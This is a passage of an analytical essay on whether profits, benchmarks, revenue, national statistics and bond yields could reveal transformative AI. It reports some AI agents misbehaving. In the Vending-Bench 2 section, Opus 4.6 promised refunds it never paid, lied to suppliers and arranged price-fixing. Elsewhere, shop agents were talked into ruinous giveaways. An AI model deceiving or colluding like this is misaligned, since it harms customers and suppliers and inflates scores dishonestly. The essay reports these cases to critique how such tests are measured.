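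Weighting jobs by pay makes a large difference. Suppose an economy has 80 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 20 engineers who earn $150,000. The cleaners earn $2.4 million in total and the engineers $3 million. An AI that can do only the engineers' work can do 20% of the jobs, but those jobs account for about 56% of the pay, so it meets Mann's threshold without being able to do any of the cleaners' work. Critics in the summary object to this bias towards office work. They also object that 50% is arbitrary, and that an AI could be good enough for half of all jobs long before organisations were ready to use it. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is causing very large economic and social changes.

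Price competition affects Mann's test less than Suleyman's. An AI accountant passes if employers would hire it, whether its developer charges them $5,000 a month or $5. However, whoever runs the test would have to set the pay weights in advance. Otherwise, an AI that did accounting well could drive down accountants' wages, so accounting would count for less of the total and the AI's score could fall.

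### Shops run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried something like Suleyman's idea on a much smaller scale. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

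In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into giving a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models, had better software for tracking costs and stock, and reported to another AI agent that acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive seems to have helped less, since it approved requests to treat customers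 leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

That month the Wall Street Journal reported on its own newsroom trial of Claudius. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Claudius knew a lot about retail, but people could easily talk it into bad deals. A test that only asked it questions about business might have missed this, which is a good reason to run trials with real money. But the profits are hard to interpret. Anthropic changed the model, the software and the procedures between the two phases, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the model became. People also did the physical work. If a shop makes $150 a week and someone spends five unpaid hours restocking it, paying that person $30 an hour would remove the profit. The customers worked for Anthropic, which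 made the model, so some of them were probably buying things for fun.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs uses a simulation to test repeatedly how well AI agents run a business. In the original version, described in Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human player. But the human result comes from one person playing once, and Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Some agents failed after misunderstanding a delivery date, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

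In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the average final bank balance across five runs, each again starting from $500.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
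| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Andon Labs' estimate for a good strategy | About $63,000 |

The newest of these models, Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026, and all three developers have since released stronger ones. The table is better evidence of how quickly models were improving than of what they can do now.

Some of that improvement came from cheating. Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it didn't pay and lied to suppliers about its other offers. In a version with several competing machines, it also arranged to fix prices. In a real business, these tactics could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Unless the simulation includes those consequences, the tactics raise the agent's dollar score just as skill would.

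### Trading contests

Trading produces results faster than running a shop and needs almost no physical help. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. The contest, called Alpha Arena, lasted 17 days, and all the models received the same market data and instructions.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
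| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models lost 28% of their money. The ranking had little to do with general ability, since GPT-5 was among the strongest models at the time and came last. DeepSeek had more than doubled its money at one point, so the contest would have had a different winner if it had ended a week earlier.

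Luck alone could produce results like these. The models could borrow to make larger bets, so their accounts rose and fell sharply. If six traders had no skill and each account typically moved by 8% in a day, a typical trader would end up about 33% above or below the starting point after 17 days, and the best of the six would gain about 42% on average. The winner's 22% gain is therefore not evidence of skill.

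Contests would have to run much longer to show whether a model's profits came from skill. A strategy that earned 20% in an average year, and typically varied by 20 percentage points around that, would be excellent, but it would still take about four years of results to be reasonably confident that the profits weren't luck. By then, the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Nof1 held another contest late in 2025, in which eight models traded American shares under four sets of rules. Only an experimental version of Grok made money overall, gaining about 12%. Having 32 accounts helps to separate skill from luck, but they all traded in the same market over the same few weeks, so a strategy that happened to suit that market could do well in several of them. Even a real trading advantage would show only that the model could trade, as it did for Renaissance's Medallion fund.

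### Revenue growth

The developers' own sales avoid some of these problems, because they involve billions of dollars and thousands of customers. Anthropic's sales are the best documented, since the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares. The annual and half-year figures below come from the Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compared with the same period a year earlier | Operating loss |
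|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | | $551m |
| 2024 | $386m | 9.4 times | $2,980m |
| 2025 | $4,585m | 11.9 times | $8,060m |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286m | 14 times | $693m |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from over 140% to about 47%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year to $10 billion.

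Most successful start-ups grow very fast for a short time, when customers first discover a product that suits them, and then slow down. To keep growing quickly from a large base, a company usually needs new products that are useful for more kinds of work. If an AI developer still doubled its revenue every year after reaching $100 billion, its models would probably be getting much more useful. Such growth might also mean that today's models have more economic potential than they seem to.

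Anthropic is close to the size at which this would be a serious test. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, and one more quarter of 47% growth would take that to about $100 billion. From there, growth of 19% a quarter would double its revenue in a year. If a company close to transformative AI had a 70% chance of growing that fast, and one that wasn't close had a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 3.5. Seeing such growth would then raise a prior probability of 10% that the company was close to transformative AI to 28%.

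The ratio is modest because revenue can also grow quickly when businesses adopt existing models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose about 12.5 times, from about 950 to 11,900, by September 2026, which is close to the growth in revenue. Some of these customers may have been new to AI, and others may have spent more because the models had improved, but the totals don't separate the two. Growth can also depend on the supply of computers, which both companies have been short of.

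Large customers add further uncertainty. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8 billion, so the growth rate could change noticeably if one of them switched providers. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

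Comparing the companies is harder still, because they have historically calculated revenue differently. For example, when a developer sells through another company's cloud service, a customer might pay $100 and the cloud company might keep $20. The developer may then report revenue of $100 or $80, depending on the contract and the accounting rules. The choice matters for Anthropic because nearly half its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

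OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders rely mostly on leaks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's sales pace hadn't changed in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. If so, growth stopped suddenly after reaching almost 50% in the third quarter. But EconoTimes doesn't name its source, and Axios had reported in late September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was already near $70 billion. That $20 billion difference is too large for anyone to conclude much from two months of OpenAI's growth.

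### Narrow systems can be very profitable

A system can make a lot of money without being general. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in net profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. The software behind that business ranks search results and predicts which advertisements people will click, but it can't run a hospital or design an engine. If $100 billion of profit were enough to prove AGI, Google's advertising system would have qualified on its 2024 results.

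Microsoft and OpenAI's reported definition would have avoided this mistake if it also required the systems to outperform people at most valuable work. But that requirement would then mostly determine what counts as AGI, and someone would still have to judge whether a system meets it. Profit alone can't settle that, because a system could earn as much from one very lucrative job as from a thousand different ones. Drugs from Isomorphic Labs, for example, could become very profitable without showing that its software can do anything else.

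A breakdown of the revenue would be more informative. If a company sold the same model to accountants, engineers, hospitals and film studios, and no group provided more than a small part of its income, the model would have to be useful for many kinds of work. Even this wouldn't prove that the model could do all of anyone's job, since spreadsheet programs also have customers in every industry.

### Capable systems can earn very little

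Conversely, an AI is not necessarily limited just because its developer makes little money. Profit is only the part of an invention's value to society that the seller keeps, and that value also includes what customers gain.

Suppose businesses pay people $100 to process an insurance claim, and there are a billion claims a year. A strong AI can process a claim by itself at a computing cost of $1. A weaker AI also costs $1 a claim to run, but it only helps people work faster, which reduces the cost of their work from $100 to $80 a claim.

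| AI | Sellers | Price per claim | Developers' profit, before development costs | Customers' savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | One | $100 | $99bn | $0 |
| Strong | Several with equally good models | $1 | $0 | $99bn |
| Weaker | One | $20 | $19bn | $0 |

A single seller can charge almost as much as its AI saves the customer. When several developers sell equally good models, Bertrand competition pushes the price down to the running cost. The strong AI creates $99 billion of value in both cases, but under competition all of it goes to the customers, and the developers lose what they spent on building their models. The weaker AI has no competitors and earns its owner $19 billion, so ranking the systems by profit would put the weaker one first.

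Real markets rarely reach either extreme, but sellers of new technology usually keep very little of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American companies kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, an AI would have to create about $4.5 trillion of value for its developer to make $100 billion.

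OpenAI may illustrate the gap between value and profit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. That leaves nearly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. If the free version were worth $5 a month to each of them (an invented figure), they would gain about $65 billion a year, while OpenAI would receive only what advertisers paid to reach them. OpenAI has also been cutting its prices, which can hold back revenue even as customers get better models.

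In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Much of this 19-fold difference reflects how many free users each company serves and how much it spends on future models, so it does not show how the companies' models compare in quality.

A company that used its AI instead of selling it could keep more of the value, at least until its rivals did the same. High profits would therefore be better evidence of transformative AI if one company was far ahead. When several companies have similar models, low profits are very weak evidence about whether those models are transformative.

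### Managing the number

Even an honest company can choose between very different measures of profit. Anthropic's results for the first six months of 2026 illustrate this.

| Measure | Anthropic's result, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | $80.7bn loss |
| Operating result | $693m loss |
| Adjusted operating result | $1.6bn profit |
| Cash from operations | $3.9bn inflow |

Most of the net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge for notes that investors could convert into Anthropic's shares. As investors valued the company more highly, the notes became more valuable and the reported loss grew. The adjusted result leaves out payments to staff in shares and some charitable donations. If a contract simply required a "profit", whether the company had met that requirement could depend on which of these measures applied.

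A developer can also raise its profit without improving its AI. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion that half-year on computing for training, research and internal use. Cutting this by a quarter would have turned its operating loss into a profit of about $800 million, but slowed progress on its next model.

In an ordinary company, shareholders would eventually object to such cuts, but a contract that rewards the company for reaching a target can make them worthwhile. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the Irish Times. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate, that would be $8 billion a year, ignoring the cap. Under the October 2025 terms, the bill would have stopped growing as soon as the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to seek an early verdict and Microsoft an equally strong reason to resist one.

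If the profit threshold still applied, both companies could also have influenced whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI could have cut research or raised prices. It could also have produced an optimistic forecast, since its systems only had to be capable of generating the money. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, could have changed what it charged. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a 10% difference in price would have changed OpenAI's total costs by $25 billion, a quarter of the reported threshold. There is no evidence that either company did any of this.

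The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI whenever it suited the company. But AI experts have no special ability to forecast a company's profits, and they would have depended on the two companies for much of their information. The companies' leaders had also dismissed the term itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the October agreement. He and OpenAI's chief scientist also said that they would decide what counted as an autonomous AI researcher when the time came.

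The April 2026 terms remove most of these incentives. OpenAI's payments end in 2030 regardless of what its systems can do, or earlier if they reach the cap. OpenAI can reach the cap sooner only by selling more.

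## Do markets and national statistics give a clearer signal?

OpenAI and Microsoft could each have influenced whether OpenAI met its reported profit target, and every developer decides what to sell, patent and withhold. No single company controls the interest rate on government bonds or a country's productivity figures, so these should be much harder to manipulate. They might also reveal a transformative system that its owner never announced, if the system had begun to affect the rest of the economy.

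Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, recommends watching four kinds of "harbingers of AGI": breakthroughs in AI research, the performance of new AI products, the use of AI across the economy, and trends in financial markets. Developers supply most of the evidence about research and products, and they choose when to publish it. Business use of AI and bond prices depend on millions of other people. Korinek warns that financial markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts, but thinks they are useful because investors look ahead.

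### Tests for accelerating growth

William Nordhaus, who had earlier estimated how little of an innovation's value companies keep, asked in 2021 whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which AI would make growth accelerate rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes a tracker that uses three of them.

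| Nordhaus's test | Why AI might cause it | Does Stanford use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers | AI does work that only people could do before | No, because it is hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | The same workers and machines produce more | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income moves from workers to the owners of machines | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | Businesses build many more machines | No, because the ratio could also fall |
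| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | AI runs on computers and software | Yes |
| Official accounts miss more of the productivity growth | Many benefits are free or hard to price | Not yet, for lack of regular estimates |

Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. Companies might build a lot of equipment before AI raised output much, which would push the ratio up. But a highly automated economy might produce so much with each machine that the ratio fell.

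The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers 12 indicators, including economic growth, real interest rates and electricity generation. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, six showed no evidence, four mild and two strong. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either month.

The strong evidence comes from capital's share of income and the share of software and research in businesses' fixed assets, but both were rising long before ChatGPT. Economists have other explanations for the growing capital share, including older kinds of automation, factories moving abroad and the market power of large companies. Businesses have been investing more in software and research for decades.

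Stanford's scoring deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. It compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, not with where that trend would be today. In a hypothetical example, software and research make up 20% of business assets in 2010 and gain 0.3 percentage points every year, reaching 24.8% in 2026. The share grows at a constant pace, so AI need not have had any effect. But if the share normally varies by only one point around its trend, 24.8% is far enough above the 2010 level to earn a "strong" rating. This method makes sense if a transformation would complete a long shift from workers to machines, but it can't show that recent AI is responsible.

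An indicator gets at least a mild rating if it is in the top 20% of the values that Stanford's statistical model would produce without a transformation. So even if nothing had changed since 2010, an average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would reach that level by chance. Five did in May, which is more than chance would usually produce, but several indicators overlap and tend to rise together.

The mild ratings in July were for real interest rates, electricity generation, computing equipment as a share of business equipment, and software as a share of software and research. All four could rise just because companies are borrowing to build data centres, whether or not the AI inside them is useful. So far the tracker shows more signs of spending on AI than of results from it, since the growth rates of output and productivity hadn't changed noticeably.

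A rise in one of the neutral indicators would be much harder to attribute to something other than AI. Stanford estimates how much of each dollar customers spend on electronics goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour. The share is currently flat or falling slightly.

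Stanford also tracks employment at 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year, while it has grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed occupations. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. AI may be reducing the demand for beginners, but researchers disagree. One study that Stanford cites attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. In another, from Denmark, changes in employment at each firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. Even if AI is the cause, it could replace some junior programmers and customer service workers without being transformative.

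### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Investors could react to transformative AI long before it changed what the economy produces. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply if investors expected such AI.

The argument depends on why people save. Someone who earns $50,000 now and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter much less to them when they are rich. They might even want to borrow against their future income. If most people were in this position, many would want to borrow and few would want to save, so interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

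People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, because they don't expect to be alive to spend the money. Interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect faster growth or extinction. This makes rates easier to interpret than share prices, which faster growth might raise but a risk of extinction would lower.

The simplest version of the theory has a short formula:

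r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, and σ is their willingness to shift consumption from one time to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so an annual risk of 2% would add about two percentage points.

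These figures assume that investors are certain about the future. The effect is much smaller if they only think rapid growth is possible. A safe bond is worth most to people in a future where they are still relatively poor, so that future still dominates the bond's price. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year bond, with growth either staying at 1% or jumping to 30% after ten years.

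| Chance of the jump, according to investors | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

The actual 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but still within historical norms. He concluded that markets were not confidently predicting the changes that many people in San Francisco expect soon. The table supports him, but it also shows that a 10% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate by less than half a point, so investors could be giving it that chance even at the current rate.

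A change that small is easily mistaken for the effect of something else. Halperin thinks interest rates have risen since the pandemic probably because central banks have been fighting inflation, and that technology companies' borrowing for data centres has probably pushed them up too. He thinks even 5% annual growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

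### Why interest rates could mislead

In the online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low rates could mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that the market is badly wrong about it. The market could be wrong if few bond traders have seriously considered the possibility of such AI. Halperin notes that people who expect a transformation are investing tens of billions of dollars in it, but the US government bond market is worth tens of trillions.

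Traders who spotted such a mistake would have a strong incentive to bet against it. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price when its interest rate rises by one percentage point. But someone who bets on higher rates makes money only when other investors come to agree, and could run out of money first.

A more basic problem is that bond prices can reflect only what investors know or suspect. If a developer secretly built a transformative system, as in Tegmark's story, interest rates would not react unless the developer or its staff traded on that knowledge.

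Rates might also stay low even if investors expect rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept an exception of this kind. If AI kept creating new goods that people badly wanted, an extra dollar could remain valuable even to someone very rich, so people would still have a reason to save.

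The theory might also fail because of who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports on an economic model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. If the people who buy safe bonds don't share in those gains, or expect their wages to fall, they have more reason to save.

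Uncertainty has a similar effect, because people save more when they can't tell what is coming. Wachter and Wachter estimate that technology companies' spending on AI implies growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, but in their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The simple formula with σ equal to 1 would predict a rise of five percentage points if growth had previously been 2%.

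Using survey forecasts from 89 countries and other data, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect more growth. Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. Nobody has data from a country that expected to grow by 30% a year for decades, so the prediction for transformative AI depends heavily on the theory.

### Bond yields around model releases

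Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for smaller changes in investors' beliefs. The latest version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds, meaning the annual return to someone who buys at the current price, changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance would produce equally large changes.

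Yields fell after new models were released, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that they would rise if the models made investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, changed after each release. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, and didn't rise around the others.

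Random dates produced changes as large as those for the 17 releases only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Another test, which doesn't assume that release dates are random, gave a less convincing 12%, but it had to leave out the most recent releases.

Taken literally, the simple theory implies that the average release made investors either expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly or consider an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, about 0.1 points a year less likely. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Bond investors probably did not become that pessimistic during an investment boom. Andrews and Farboodi stressed lower growth expectations in an earlier version that covered releases in 2023 and 2024, but they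 give more weight to other explanations in the latest version.

One possibility is that good news about AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain by buying bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that faster growth could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also have moved around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern.

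The stock market gives another reason for caution. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, should be one of the first companies to benefit from good news about AI, but its shares mostly moved around the releases as they would have around random dates. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Investors may therefore be reacting to who will profit from a model as well as to how capable it is.

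Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of broad economic effects seriously. That seems reasonable, but economists don't agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields. Until they do, a rise or fall in yields is weak evidence of whether transformative AI has become more likely. The study also covers only models that companies released, so it can't show how investors would respond to one that a developer withheld.

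### Why statistics come late

Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but the big improvement in American factory productivity came in the 1920s. At first, many factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which they often couldn't do until they needed a new building. A statistician in 1900 would have seen little effect of electricity in the productivity figures, although the technology already worked.

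AI may spread faster, because a business can start using it without a new building. But the business still has to reorganise its work, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it and how much it changes society. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but would not automate all labour until 2116. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, much less than the 69-year gap between these two forecasts.

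Productivity growth also varies a lot from year to year, which can hide a real change. Suppose it averages 1.5% and typically differs from that by 1.5 points in a given year. If AI added half a point, we would need about 36 years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had risen. One extra point would take nine years to detect, while five extra points would be clear almost immediately. Statistics therefore take longest to detect modest changes, and even a very powerful AI might cause only a modest change while few businesses were using it.

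Klein (2026), who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, judged that excitement about productivity still came more from expectations than from hard data. Even a productivity boom wouldn't prove much on its own. During the last American boom, which began in the mid-1990s and lasted about eight years, output per hour rose 14% above its earlier trend (Klein, 2026). That gain was large but wasn't comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and growth then returned to its old rate.

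### What a transformation would look like

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes more distinctive evidence. It models the American economy to 2030 in three scenarios, without estimating how likely each one is. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one.

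In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is growing by 15% a year. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals and office staff, are unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, but wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because demand for physical work such as construction has grown.

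It would be hard to explain this combination without AI. A recession can put many people out of work, but output normally falls at the same time. A country can grow by 15% a year when it recovers from a war or discovers oil, but that doesn't usually leave a fifth of its office workers unemployed. The speed would also be evidence, because a 15-point fall in workers' share of income within a few years would be far faster than the slow trend that Stanford already rates as strong evidence.

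However, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues say that AI's muted effects on the labour market so far are consistent with either modest change or the very beginning of a much more extreme scenario. The statistics available in 2026 are therefore about equally likely under either scenario.

The extreme scenario also depends on many businesses using AI. Korinek and colleagues find that even in this scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work. They think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. But if the estimate is roughly right, most of the extra output comes from AI doing ordinary work across the economy, which requires someone to supply businesses with AI.

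National statistics would probably reveal transformative AI sooner if its owner sold it widely than if the owner kept it, as dragonwriter expects. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year. If a developer kept its system and its own companies added $100 billion to GDP, they would raise it by only about a third of 1%, which statisticians couldn't tell apart from ordinary growth.

### Early evidence or reliable evidence

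Developers' actions can be visible years before the national accounts change. Within weeks of Anthropic's staff starting to use Mythos, the public learned that the company was withholding it, but that decision had several possible explanations. GDP growth of 15% a year would have far fewer explanations, and no company could fake it. But it might come long after the first transformative system, and it wouldn't show who had built that system.

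Bond yields can change within days, and no developer can set them. But investors learn about AI largely from what developers release and announce, so bond yields can reflect the same misreadings. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid progress is the use of AI to speed up AI research. They want developers to measure this in a standard way, because they expect outsiders who rely on indirect signals to be much less accurate.
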